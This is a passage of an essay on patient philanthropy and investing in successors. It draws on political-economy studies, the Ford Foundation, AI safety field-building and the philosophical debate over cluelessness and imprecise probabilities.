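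The opposite view is that the decisive period is close, perhaps because artificial general intelligence could soon make some regime or set of values permanent. Money that arrives after such a lock-in may be worth very little. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that the next few years are decisive, in which case a dollar spent during them would do k units of good. If they are not decisive, a dollar does 1 unit of good if spent now and 4.5 if saved for fifty years. Counting money after a lock-in as worth nothing, spending now is worth 0.3k + 0.7, while saving is worth 0.7 × 4.5, or 3.15. She should spend now only if k is above about 8.

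So even a substantial chance of lock-in doesn't settle whether the donor should save, unless she can find something to fund that would affect what is locked in. The decisive period may also be near but not yet have started. If she expects it to begin in twenty years, she can invest until then and, at a δ of 2%, expect to have e^(0.03 × 20), or about 1.8, times as much to spend.

Founders Pledge calls this strategy "watch then pounce", and it requires the donor or her successors to recognise when to spend. The coronavirus pandemic was an early test of this judgement for patient donors. *The case for ignoring the world's current problems* (Pablo, 2020) reports that in March 2020 Trammell thought the pandemic was unlikely to be one of the moments they should be saving for.

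## What has happened when successors with other aims inherited the means?

Patient donors have to guess what later trustees will do with their money. They have some evidence from governments that lost elections to their rivals, charities whose founders died, and movements that trained people who went on to do something else. Most of this evidence covers decades rather than centuries, and the people handing over power often knew who would take it next. But it shows how people have treated successors they disagreed with, and what happened to some of the things they left behind.

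### Governments that expect to lose power

A tax office built by one government passes to whoever wins the next election. *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) models a country with two groups, one of which governs at any time. The ruling group decides how much to invest in the state's ability to collect taxes and enforce contracts, without knowing whether it will still be in power to use it. If the country later faces a serious threat such as war, whichever group governs then will spend the taxes on defence, which benefits both. Otherwise, it will spend them on itself.

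A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this affects the decision. Suppose each group pays half of all taxes, and the ruling group can build a tax office that will later raise 1 extra unit. In a war, that unit buys defence worth 1.5 to each group, so the ruling group gains 1 after paying its half. In peace, whoever governs keeps the whole unit, so the group that built the office gains 0.5 if it is still in power and loses 0.5 if it isn't. If p is its chance of keeping power and q is the chance of war, the office is worth

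q + (1 − q)(p − 0.5)

to the group that builds it. The last two rows of the table change the rules, so that a constitution guarantees the losers 40% of peacetime revenue.

| Chance of keeping power | Chance of war | Losers' share in peacetime | Value of the tax office to its builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 10% | 0 | −0.17 |
| 20% | 40% | 0 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 0.05 |
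| 80% | 10% | 40% | 0.15 |

A group that expects to lose power would refuse the tax office in the second row even if it cost nothing. It would accept if the chance of war rose to 40%, because its rivals would then be likely enough to spend the money on something both groups need. It would also narrowly accept if the constitution protected the losers. But this protection makes the office less attractive to a group that expects to stay in power, since it will have to share the proceeds. Besley and Persson likewise find that protecting the losers can weaken the incentive to invest when a group's political power exceeds its share of the country's wealth.

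If power changes hands often enough, each group expects to lose it soon and neither builds a tax office. In the model, either group may still pay for courts, because enforceable contracts raise its members' incomes whoever governs. But a group confident of keeping power may build a bigger tax office than the country as a whole would want, so that it can take more from everyone else.

Besley and Persson illustrate the effect of security with England after the revolution of 1688. While the Whig party dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759, taxes rose from about 16% to 20% of national income. Between 1803 and 1812 Britain could raise 36%, which helped it fight Napoleon. The capacity outlived the politicians who built it by half a century, and their successors used it for a war that few of its builders could have foreseen.

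Besley and Persson also compare countries. Those that spent more of the years from 1816 to 1975 fighting foreign wars tend to have more private lending and rely more on income taxes today, and parliamentary democracies do better on several of the same measures. They stress that these are only correlations. The link with war is weaker within regions than between them, states that collapsed may be missing from the data, and strong states may have been readier to fight. They also know of no systematic evidence on the prediction closest to an investor's worry about rivals, which is that political stability matters more where the losers have little protection.

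### Using debt to tie a successor's hands

An outgoing government can do more than refuse to build. It can also spend money that its successor would otherwise have had. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models parties that disagree about what to buy. A government that cares about defence and expects to lose to one that cares about welfare can borrow to buy weapons now. Its successor will have to repay the loan largely by cutting welfare, which the outgoing government hardly values. A welfare party facing defeat has the same reason to borrow. Both therefore run up too much debt, especially when they disagree strongly and expect to lose.

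Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson had published a different model in 1989, in which the parties disagree about how much to spend. A right-wing government that expects to lose cuts taxes and borrows, so that its successor can afford less. A left-wing government in the same position pays off debt, because it expects its thriftier successor to spend part of the extra money on public services.

Disagreement alone does not give a government a reason to leave its rivals poor. The left-wing government in this model invests in successors who want less public spending than it does, because they will still spend some of what it leaves them on things it values. This corresponds to the case in the funding model where successors do some good with each unit, but less than the investor would like.

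Pettersson-Lidbom (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested both theories on 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994. Four earlier studies, using American data or comparisons between rich countries, had found no systematic evidence that governments use debt in this way. Swedish municipalities were better suited to a test because they all had the same rules, held elections at the same time every three years, and had parties that were easy to place on the left or the right. The seven elections in the period gave 1,939 observations, and he used the 1,628 where one side had a majority on the council.

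Nobody recorded how likely each government thought it was to lose, so Pettersson-Lidbom first used whether it did lose. This is a crude measure, since some governments lose unexpectedly. He then estimated the risk from how often power changed hands in each municipality. Power never changed hands in 117 municipalities and did so at least three times in 90. He also controlled for inherited debt, income, population, and the numbers of young and old people.

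With the second method, he estimated that a right-wing government certain of defeat would leave 1,654 kronor more debt per resident than one certain of winning (about 15% of the average debt), while a left-wing government certain of defeat would leave 1,279 kronor less (about 11%). These results fit Persson and Svensson's model and count against Alesina and Tabellini's, at least for Swedish local politics. An earlier version of Pettersson-Lidbom's study also found that newly elected governments cut spending and raised taxes more when they inherited more debt, so using debt to constrain successors seems to have worked.

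The main weakness is that municipalities where power often changes hands may differ in other ways that affect borrowing. A statistical test found no sign of such differences, and related work that compared each municipality with itself over time found a similar pattern. Around elections, debt rose by 6–7% under governments that went on to win, 12% under right-wing governments that lost, and only 1.5% under left-wing governments that lost. The figures for "certain" defeat also come from fitting a straight line, though few governments can have been certain of the result.

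The politicians in this study knew their rivals and could expect to meet them again in three years. Someone investing for the year 2300 doesn't know whether her successors will be more generous than she is or less, so she can't tell which party's strategy to copy.

### The Ford family and its foundation

Foundations show what happens over a somewhat longer period. Edsel Ford set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000, and bequests from him and his father, Henry, later made it the largest foundation in the world. Ford and Walker recount in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended...* that its charter set out only "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, became its president in 1943. He helped enlarge the board beyond the family and resigned from the board in December 1976.

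In his letter resigning from the Ford Foundation's board, Henry Ford II complained that many people working in philanthropy had forgotten that the foundation was "a creature of capitalism". According to Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, the letter became both an origin story and a cautionary tale for conservative donors, who concluded that a foundation will drift away from its founder, and probably to the left.

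Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, objects that the Ford Foundation could not have departed from its donors' intentions, because the donors never stated them specifically enough. Henry Ford II appointed the committee that wrote the foundation's mission, and he still praised its report in a 1973 interview. But in the same interview he called himself stupid for not realising, as a young man, that he would lose control once the board grew. Fleishman calls this "donor remorse".

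Capital Research Center, which argues for respecting donors' intentions, rejects this reading. It recounts that the foundation turned down the family's requests to help the Henry Ford Hospital, which served poor people in Detroit, before finally giving it $100 million and making clear that there would be no more. In his letter, quoted by Time, Ford said he took pride in the foundation but had also found it a source of "plain irritation".

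Both sides may be right, since a donor can lose control of a gift without its recipients breaking any promise. The vague charter let the trustees take up problems that Edsel Ford could not have anticipated, but it made it impossible to show that they had gone too far. In 2015 Darren Walker, then the foundation's president, quoted Henry Ford II's "creature of capitalism" letter to support a new focus on inequality, arguing that reducing inequality was a way to strengthen capitalism, as Ford had asked. A member of the Ford family rejoined the board in 2019.

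This one famous quarrel is poor evidence of how often foundations drift. Fleishman maintains that many of the largest and most admired American foundations have never drifted. But he is defending permanent foundations against their critics, and drift is easier to deny when the original aims were broad.

### Restrictions and spending down

A donor who wants to avoid Ford's regret can make a restricted gift, which recipients may legally use only for the purpose she names. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to the city for a boarding school for poor white orphan boys. The school opened in 1848 and admitted no Black pupils until 1968, after years of protests and lawsuits.

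Girard's conditions kept his money devoted to educating orphans for well over a century, which few founders can expect. They also kept Black children out long after many people in Philadelphia had come to see this as an injustice. In the sea-wall example, a similar condition would require building to a fixed height whatever anyone later learned about the sea. It would keep biased successors from changing the plan, but it would also stop successors who were right to change it.

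Under a doctrine called cy près (roughly, "as near as possible"), a court may redirect a charitable trust to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible, impractical or illegal. If a donor leaves money to treat a disease that later disappears, a court might let the trustees treat a related one. Traditionally, it isn't enough that the trustees have found a better use for the money. This protects the donor's wishes, but a purpose can become fairly pointless long before a court will change it. The judges who decide are also successors, with their own views about what counts as similar.

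Another safeguard is spending down, or giving away the whole endowment by a deadline. John Olin, a chemicals and munitions manufacturer, took Henry Ford II's resignation as a warning and told his trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes. The John M. Olin Foundation made its last grants in 2005. Spending down meant Olin could know the people who would spend his money, but he gave up whatever it might have earned and achieved later.

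That can be a large loss, since money growing at 5% a year for fifty years becomes more than eleven times as large. But Olin worried that opponents would take over the money, and growth would have strengthened them too. If he had expected later trustees only to waste it, even a small chance of loyal ones might have justified saving it. William Simon, the president of Olin's foundation, wanted business leaders to stop the "absurd financing of one's philosophical enemies".

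Fleishman fears that if donors give up on permanent foundations, the rest of America will lose a source of money for starting and developing new civic organisations. The Ford Foundation has given away about $80 billion, adjusted for inflation, and still has an endowment of $16 billion. But trustees can still decide to close a permanent foundation. Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that Ford's trustees had considered closing it before they decided to cut its budget and staff by nearly half.

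### Did AI safety recruiters help to create the AI companies?

The field of AI safety, which tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, is a more recent case. Its funders have invested heavily in training and recruitment. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that the number of people working full time on the problem grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025.

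In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya argues for more of this investment. Asya works for Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Asya argues that if you persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on an important problem, you nearly double your lifetime impact. This depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people like your friend.

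In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes. 60% listed at least one programme or organisation the team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, by 20%. 80,000 Hours credits some of the field's growth to advances in language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment.

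The survey is good evidence that these programmes influence careers, but weaker evidence that they do so on the scale it suggests. It covered people who had entered the field or might soon do so, not everyone who attended the programmes, and they may have been wrong about what they would have done otherwise. It also did not measure how much good they went on to do. Asya describes someone who led a student AI safety group at Harvard and now works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, and whether that is a success depends partly on what one thinks of OpenAI.

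A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argued that, loosely speaking, earlier capacity-building led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies count, the commenter wrote, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far. The commenter was unsure whether they should count, and gave no evidence that they would not have been founded without it. The worry is that people who learned to take powerful AI seriously used that knowledge, and the contacts they had made, to build it sooner.

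Another commenter, Habryka, replied that anyone who counts the costs this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The same movement warned about AI for years before most people took the subject seriously, and this record now gives it some credibility with people deciding what to do. Habryka thought this credibility might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but also found it quite plausible that the overall effect had been strongly negative.

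Asya is more optimistic, replying that without the movement the world would probably have faced these risks with less understanding and would have gained little useful time to prepare. Asya also expects new recruitment to speed up AI much less than earlier efforts may have, because so many other people now invest in AI. But Asya accepts that capacity-building can do harm, for instance by giving influence to people who make the field worse, and counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, among the movement's substantial negatives.

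Among former participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, eight reportedly work in safety for every one who works on making AI more capable. At that ratio, the programme does good overall unless the average participant who goes on to make AI more capable does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good.

An average like this may not address the critics' point, because founding a major company can have far more effect than a typical career. Suppose a programme trains 1,000 people, of whom 999 each do 1 unit of good and one starts a company that does 2,000 units of harm. Then 99.9% of the trainees do good, but the programme does about 1,000 units more harm than good overall. One unusually good outcome could just as easily outweigh many harmful ones.

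To settle the dispute, someone would need to estimate whether the companies would have appeared anyway, and how much later. Early correspondence and funding records could show how far the founders, first investors and first employees depended on the movement. The next step would be to compare the companies' progress with that of rivals unconnected to it, and to ask what governments and researchers would have done with any extra time. A simpler test for newer programmes would be to follow applicants who were narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, and compare how many in each group later worked on safety, worked on making AI more capable, or left the field.

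Even a complete answer would cover only a few decades. Asya observes that recruits often start doing useful work within a year, so funders can soon learn whether they are attracting capable people. Learning what those people do with serious power will take much longer.

### Comparing the safeguards

The donor who endows a fellowship has several safeguards against successors who disagree with her, and the easiest is to choose them herself. She can interview the first trustees, and people who already share her aims don't need detailed instructions. But those trustees will choose the next ones. If each generation has an 80% chance of appointing like-minded replacements, and a fellowship never recovers once it has drifted, about a third of such fellowships will still be run by people who share her aims after five generations. Henry Ford II felt that he had lost control sooner than that, even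 though he had helped to choose both the trustees and the senior staff.

People chosen for their concern about a problem may also disagree with the donor about the solution. If the critics of AI safety recruitment are right, some of the people who worried most about powerful AI decided that the best response was to build it. The donor should therefore ask prospective trustees what they would do in difficult cases, as well as what they care about, because well-meaning successors whose beliefs differ from hers can do harm by her standards.

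Attaching conditions to the money works better when the donor cannot choose the people. A condition can remain in force after everyone who knew her has died, but it is only as good as her foresight. She can limit the damage from poor foresight by forbidding a few clearly harmful uses, such as weapons research, instead of prescribing what the fellowship must do. She could also let a large majority of trustees amend the rules after thirty years. Debt is a much cruder way to bind successors. A Swedish council that borrowed to restrain its rivals also left them less money for spending it would have supported.

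With shared institutions, the donor doesn't have to predict who will take over. In Besley and Persson's model, a group that will probably lose power can still risk building a tax office if the law protects the losers. *Electoral Budget Cycles and Strategic Use of Debt*, a study of Swiss municipalities, similarly observes that a change of majority in a coalition government brings only limited gains and losses, so parties have less reason to adopt unsustainable policies to win re-election. The donor could copy this by giving several groups with different aims seats on the board and a guaranteed share of the grants. She would have to fund some projects she dislikes and give up the chance of her own side controlling everything.

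She could also favour information over power by spending more on teaching than on the endowment. Teaching successors is often safer than giving them money, because those with different aims may still use the knowledge in ways she approves of. Habryka makes a similar distinction in AI safety. He expects recruitment to go badly when it mainly moves people into jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming powerful themselves. He expects it to go well when it puts people where they have reason to help others understand the situation accurately.

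Governments and foundations mostly handed over money and authority, so their history provides little evidence about this last safeguard. AI safety suggests a limit to it, because someone who understands an AI system well enough to make it safer may also know how to make it more capable. A donor in this field therefore can't easily supply information without supplying power. A course on the history of medicine carries much less of this risk than one on engineering viruses, even if the same graduates take both.

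## Does building capacity help when long-run effects cannot be foreseen?

People who know AI safety well disagree about whether recruiting for it has done more good than harm, even with years of results. A donor who endows a fellowship today has no results yet, and the fellowship's effects may continue for thousands of years. If her evidence is too thin or too mixed to say whether those effects will be good or bad on balance, she is clueless about them. Many people recommend investing in successors as a response to cluelessness, but critics reply that the donor is just as clueless about the effects of that investment.

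### Effects that cancel and effects that conflict

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that no one can ever foresee the long-run effects of their actions. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, which leads to the birth of Adolf Hitler some two thousand years later. Almost any act changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born, and what those people do will matter far more than anything the person acting could foresee. Lenman considered this a serious problem for anyone who judges acts by their total consequences.

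Hilary Greaves answered in 2016 that many such cases don't prevent us from deciding how to act. The bandit has no more reason to think that sparing the woman will lead to a tyrant or some other disaster than that killing her will. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expectation, and he can decide by the effects he can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

In what Hilary Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are systematic reasons to expect an action to do good and systematic reasons to expect it to do harm, and nothing suggests that they are equally strong. A donor's medical fellowship will change which trains its graduates catch and whom they marry, but she can ignore those effects because she has no more reason to expect good from them than harm. She can't ignore that the fellowship will also speed up medical research, which may protect people from pandemics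 but may also put dangerous techniques into more hands.

Suppose the donor knows that the fellowship will save 50 lives in her own century, and that 10¹⁴ people will live in the future if humanity survives. If the fellowship changes humanity's chance of survival by one in a trillion, it gains or loses 100 future lives in expectation. Whether the fellowship does good on balance then depends on whether it raises or lowers that chance, which nobody could ever measure.

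### When the probability is a range

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, applied this worry to charities in 2021. In one example, he compared paying for bed nets against malaria with granting the wishes of seriously ill children. The bed nets look far better if indirect effects are ignored. But studies of how saving children's lives affects birth rates use different methods and are hard to combine. Population size may in turn affect economic growth, farm animals and the risk of extinction.

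Someone who has weighed all this may still be unable to settle on a single probability. Imprecise probabilities represent her beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which is an admissible way of making her evidence precise. Mogensen considers a rule for such cases called maximality, under which option A is better than option B only if

EVₚ(A) > EVₚ(B) for every admissible probability function p.

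Suppose the donor thinks the probability x that her successors will use their capacity well is between 0.4 and 0.7. Good use has a value of +1, bad use −1, and doing nothing 0. The expected value of investing is then x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1, which ranges from −0.2 to +0.4. Investing is better than doing nothing at some admissible probabilities and worse at others, so the rule does not rank either above the other.

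That is different from calling them equally good. If they were equal, a bonus of 0.1 for investing would make it the better option. Here, the bonus moves the range to between −0.1 and +0.5, which includes values on both sides of zero, so the donor still has no ranking. The bonus would have to be larger than 0.2 for her to rank investing higher. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, and it means that a little encouraging evidence may not help her rank the options.

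Options with overlapping ranges can sometimes still be ranked, as Elliott Thornley points out in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a discussion thread begun by Tremlett (2026). Suppose a second fellowship is identical to the first except that it wastes 0.1 units on a launch party. Its range, −0.3 to +0.3, overlaps with the first's, but the first is better by 0.1 on every admissible probability. Under the rule, the first fellowship is therefore better, at least if the party has no long-run effects of its own.

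Mogensen concluded that no compelling decision theory supports the usual priorities of effective altruists while also giving serious weight to the long term and accounting for how deep our uncertainty is.

### Leaving the problem to people who know more

If the donor can't tell which projects are good, she can try to help people who will be able to tell. Griffes proposed building steering capacity as an answer to cluelessness for this reason, and the maximality rule can support it.

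Suppose a project is worth +1 if it is good and −1 if it is harmful and that, as before, the probability x that it is good lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The donor's successors share her values, will find out whether the project is good, and will go ahead only if it is. Leaving the decision to them is worth x, since they gain 1 if the project is good and lose nothing if it is harmful. For every x in this range, that is at least 0.4, which is better than doing nothing, and it is also better than going ahead now, which is worth 2x − 1. The donor can therefore be sure that she should invest in her successors' capacities even if she cannot judge the project herself.

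But the investment may also have side effects. If she can say only that their expected value lies between −1 and +1, investing is worth anything from −0.6 to +1.7, and the rule no longer ranks it above doing nothing. For the rule to favor investing, she would need to know that the expected value of the side effects is no lower than −0.4. The case for capacity building thus requires some limit on its unintended effects, as well as successors who can foresee more than she can.

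### What the investor has not thought of

Such a limit is hard to find if the donor has never considered the largest side effects. Unawareness means not having conceived of, or not fully understanding, some of the outcomes that matter. An essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, illustrates this with Lola, who may donate to a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering. This would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space.

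Lola cares about everyone who will ever live. Even if she knew every important effect of her donation on the climate and politics of the next century, she would not want to decide on that basis, because a century is a tiny part of what she cares about. Knowing its effects on the climate for ever would not be enough either, because it might also affect wars over resources, the resilience of ecosystems and which technologies become entrenched, through mechanisms that nobody has described. The essay contrasts her with someone choosing a present for an old friend. That person is also unaware of many things but can safely ignore them.

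Lola has reasons to think that the unknown benefits and harms don't cancel out. The history of technology suggests that unforeseen harms may outweigh unforeseen benefits. But people may notice arguments for leaving things alone more readily than arguments for acting, in which case she has probably overlooked more benefits than harms. These reasons support opposite conclusions and she can't compare their strength, so she again faces complex cluelessness.

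Greaves and MacAskill think people can treat unawareness much like ordinary uncertainty. They compare people today to well-meaning people in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, without considering the benefits of science. In their view, failing to think of a possibility is like lacking any other information, and a decision can still be reasonable given what the person knew. A decision-maker can group everything they have not thought of into a single "catch-all" outcome and give it a probability and a value.

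It is hard to choose a value for the catch-all. Suppose the outcomes she has considered have a total probability of 0.9 and an average value of 2, while the catch-all has a probability of 0.1 and a value between −100 and +100. Her donation is then worth between −8.2 and +11.8. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) calls this kind of figure "unawareness-inclusive expected value" and argues that it doesn't allow strategies to be compared.

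Past decisions might help her narrow the range. Tomasik's altruist in 1800 would probably have done well to promote peace and reflection, but this shows at most that those strategies worked for two centuries on one planet. The forum essay about Lola objects that nobody has a record of past attempts to improve the far future, so past results can't help her estimate the part of the total that matters most.

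### Side effects of building capacity

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has built the most detailed argument that unawareness leaves impartial altruists without guidance. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides the argument into three premises. The normative premise is that total consequences justify preferring one act to another only if we expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would assign the first a higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no basis for expecting this of either act, and the two are incomparable. The empirical premise is that our understanding of the consequences of any two real options is that coarse.

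If all three are true, impartial concern for everyone's welfare never justifies choosing one act over another. DiGiovanni adds that people would still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

The long-run effects of capacity building are hard to foresee too. In comments on the forum, DiGiovanni says that we understand the full consequences of any concrete capacity-building strategy only very coarsely, and that they plausibly include large unintended effects, for instance on lock-in. If a donor can't tell whether she is making a bad lock-in more likely, it helps her little to know that her successors will be wise if it doesn't happen.

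The danger is easiest to see with conspicuous investments, such as recruiting for AI safety or helping a democratic country develop powerful AI before its rivals. Helping the country may give its values more influence, but may also make it more likely that nobody can control the resulting AI. A further objection, from the forum essay about Lola, is that anyone who is clueless about whether our descendants' survival would be good on balance should also doubt that making them more capable would be good.

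### Learning and saving with few side effects

In August 2026 the EA Forum published replies to this argument as part of an essay competition. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays, which the judges said had not significantly changed their minds. The judges awarded three prizes but withheld a larger one of up to $50,000. Since DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, these decisions are only weak evidence that the replies fail.

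Several writers defended "low-footprint capacity building". For example, an investor can save money without publicity, or do research and share it only with people whose judgement she trusts. In the earlier calculation, this would narrow the range of side effects enough that learning would clearly be worthwhile.

But even quiet saving can have side effects, since other donors may follow the saver's example and leave an urgent opportunity unfunded. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a comment by K. Kirdan in the 2026 debate, quotes DiGiovanni's example of someone who spends her free time thinking about which interventions are robust instead of about virtue ethics. This may change which strategies come readily to her mind, and may lead her to try one that is worse than what she would have done otherwise.

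Kirdan finds it absurd to be clueless about whether learning helps. If some strategies would leave people less clueless, steps towards them should be better justified than acting at random. Learning also seems to work much the same way in every field, so it is unclear why it should fail only for people who care about everyone equally. Kirdan suggests comparing study with something that has little direct effect on the world, such as resting. People who study can end up worse off than people who rest, but the same is true of people who learn to cook.

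Kirdan admits that imprecise probabilities complicate the matter, because learning something can make a person's probabilities less precise, an effect called dilation. Suppose a donor is exactly 50% confident that a coin landed heads. She has no firm view about whether there is life on a certain planet, so her probability for that ranges from 10% to 90%. Someone who knows both answers tells her only that the coin landed heads if and only if there is life on the planet. Her probability of heads now also ranges from 10% to 90%. She would have ended up with the same range if she had heard instead that the coin landed heads if and only if there is no life there.

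Before she heard this, a bet on heads that would win 1.2 units or lose 1 was worth 0.1 to her. Afterwards, maximality allows her to turn it down. If she expects to do so, she should be willing to pay up to 0.1 beforehand to avoid hearing the message, even though it is free and true. Good's theorem on free information does not rule this out, because it assumes a single probability function. The example is contrived and does not make ignorance generally attractive, but an investor who adopts imprecise probabilities can't simply cite the theorem in favour of research.

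*The Learning Trap*, another critique, compares policies instead of single acts. It concludes that if acting reveals how the world works, a policy of exploring and then adapting beats abstaining on every admissible probability, provided it continues for long enough. For example, suppose exploring has a one-off side effect no worse than −2 and then brings a benefit of at least 0.4 a year. After five years the benefits have offset even the worst possible side effect, and from then on maximality itself favours exploring.

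A commenter replied that the necessary period might be extremely long, and that anyone who counts unlimited benefits from an endless future must also consider unlimited harms. In the example, if exploring helped to bring about a lasting dictatorship, the side effects could grow as fast as the benefits, and the policy might never catch up. The remaining disagreement was about how much people learn by acting and how soon.

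Michael St Jules asked DiGiovanni whether the expected consequences for everyone would justify anything he had ever done, such as thinking more about cluelessness, or breathing. DiGiovanni replied in Tremlett's thread on 1 September 2026 that he thought not, because every action's unintended effects on a cosmic scale dwarf its intended effects. He made an exception for Thornley's imaginary case of someone trapped with a puppy in a box that will certainly implode in ten seconds. That person has an impartial reason not to kick the puppy, but DiGiovanni could think of no real situation like it.

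This answer is consistent, but it doesn't fully meet Kirdan's challenge. A tiny effect on the risk of extinction could outweigh everything else an evening of study does, but what the student learns might also reduce that risk. DiGiovanni must hold that the unintended effects are too large and too poorly understood for this benefit to count decisively. Anyone who thinks quiet learning or saving is justified must reject that empirical premise for at least those activities, and needs a reason to believe their side effects are limited.

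### Does one dissenting probability settle the matter?

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, accepts that the side effects may be large but argues against the maximality rule. He imagines a group of beings who face torture for life, and an act whose expected effect could be anything from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality does not rank the act above doing nothing. Yet a small piece of new evidence that ruled out the added nanosecond would be enough to make the rule favour the act.

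Vinding would let one option be better than another to a degree. If L and H are the lowest and highest expected values of an act compared with doing nothing, and L is below zero and H above it, one simple measure is

D = (H + L)/(H − L).

A value of D near 1 means the act is almost fully better than doing nothing, and a value near −1 means almost fully worse. In the original example, with a range of −0.2 to +0.4, D is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, so investing is moderately better. In the torture case, D is very close to 1. Vinding presents this measure as an illustration and thinks others may be better.

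He uses the approach to recommend research that improves people's estimates, and building up money and talent that they can redirect later. He argues that new discoveries have often reversed the case for a specific project, but less often the case for keeping resources flexible. Much of the value of capacity also comes from letting people act on considerations that nobody has thought of yet, so unawareness is a reason to build it.

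In Aldred and Tremlett's report, Jesse Clifton, the third judge, objects that comparing two risky options by the midpoints of their ranges violates independence, the principle that adding the same thing to both options should not change which is better. Vinding himself gives an example with four admissible probability functions, under which the background adds −1, −1, +1 and +1 to both options.

| Option | First function | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of range |
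|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding the background changes which option has the higher midpoint from A to B, although the difference between A and B on each function stays the same. Vinding replies that it may be right for the background to matter, since an investor's expectations concern the total outcome. He also notes that such reversals can happen only where maximality would give no ranking. An investor who finds these reversals unacceptable could still look for another graded rule.

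DiGiovanni had some sympathy with the criticism of maximality but thought the difficulty would return, because an investor who has no idea how far her range extends in either direction can't say where its midpoint lies. In the earlier case, learning is worth between 0.4 and 0.7. With side effects between −5 and +5, the total runs from −4.6 to +5.7, and D is about 0.11. If the worst side effects are −7 instead, D is about −0.07. So an investor who can't say whether the worst side effects are −5 or −7 doesn't know whether learning is slightly better or slightly worse than doing nothing.

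Vinding answered that a graded rule would leave far fewer options unranked than maximality does, and that he found the arguments for building capacity stronger than those against it. He thought large, uncertain side effects should weaken the justification but not remove it. He suggested comparing the best-supported strategy with the one that seems worst, since the difference between them might be large enough to be clear despite the vagueness. In the latest reply, DiGiovanni says that our understanding may be so coarse that even degrees of justification become hopelessly vague, and that anyone who claims otherwise for a particular pair of options has the burden of proof.

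An investor who follows Vinding has to give up maximality, the part of the conceptual premise that makes two options incomparable whenever admissible probabilities disagree about which is better. DiGiovanni could also give up maximality and keep his conclusion, but he would then have to show that the vagueness is severe enough to support it, which again depends on the empirical premise.

Thornley won first prize with an argument that keeps maximality but uses it to rule out actions. Suppose a donor must choose between a fellowship worth 2x − 1, a rival programme worth 1 − 2x, and a compromise always worth −0.05, where x is a probability and any value from 0.4 to 0.7 is admissible. Maximality doesn't rank the compromise below either alternative. But tossing a coin to choose between the fellowship and the rival programme has an expected value of 0 for every admissible x, so it beats the compromise.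 Thornley thinks such reasoning probably rules out almost all actions, including giving $5 to a charity that grants the wishes of sick children.

Clifton, like Aldred and Tremlett, replies that the remaining options have very weak support. An act can be best under one admissible probability and terrible under another, as might be true of continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI company. Clifton also doubts that people can identify the remaining options in practice, or that someone with imprecise probabilities must prefer a coin toss. If the argument succeeds despite these objections, DiGiovanni's general conclusion is false, but a donor could still be unable to rule out either the fellowship or its opposite.

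### Are precise probabilities really arbitrary?

The argument would be much weaker if the donor could reasonably settle on one probability. In the first example, a probability of 0.55 gives investing a value of +0.1, so she should invest.

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks critics of precise probabilities confuse the question of how to arrive at a number with the question of which number the evidence supports. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Chappell argues that the evidence could support an exact number even if nobody can describe a reliable method for finding it.

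DiGiovanni replies that he isn't asking for a method. When he compares one precise probability with another, even counting his intuitions, the reasons still don't seem to favour either. This matters for the donor because a probability of 0.49 would make investing worth −0.02. If her evidence supports 0.49 no less than 0.55, picking the higher number amounts to deciding to invest without a reason.

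There is also a practical argument for precision. Suppose the donor has the fellowship with a bonus of 0.05. Maximality allows her to exchange it for doing nothing, because neither option beats the other, and then to exchange doing nothing for the same fellowship without the bonus. She ends up 0.05 worse off on every admissible probability. In DiGiovanni's view, this argument assumes that she must make each choice without regard to earlier ones. She could avoid the loss by remembering that she gave up a better version of the fellowship and refusing the worse one.

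Chappell also thinks that some comparisons are obvious enough to need no further defence. DiGiovanni agrees that everyone must take some beliefs as basic, but he finds it very implausible that a judgement about an act's total consequences could be basic, because those consequences are so complex. He says he is unsure how he and Chappell could make progress on this point.

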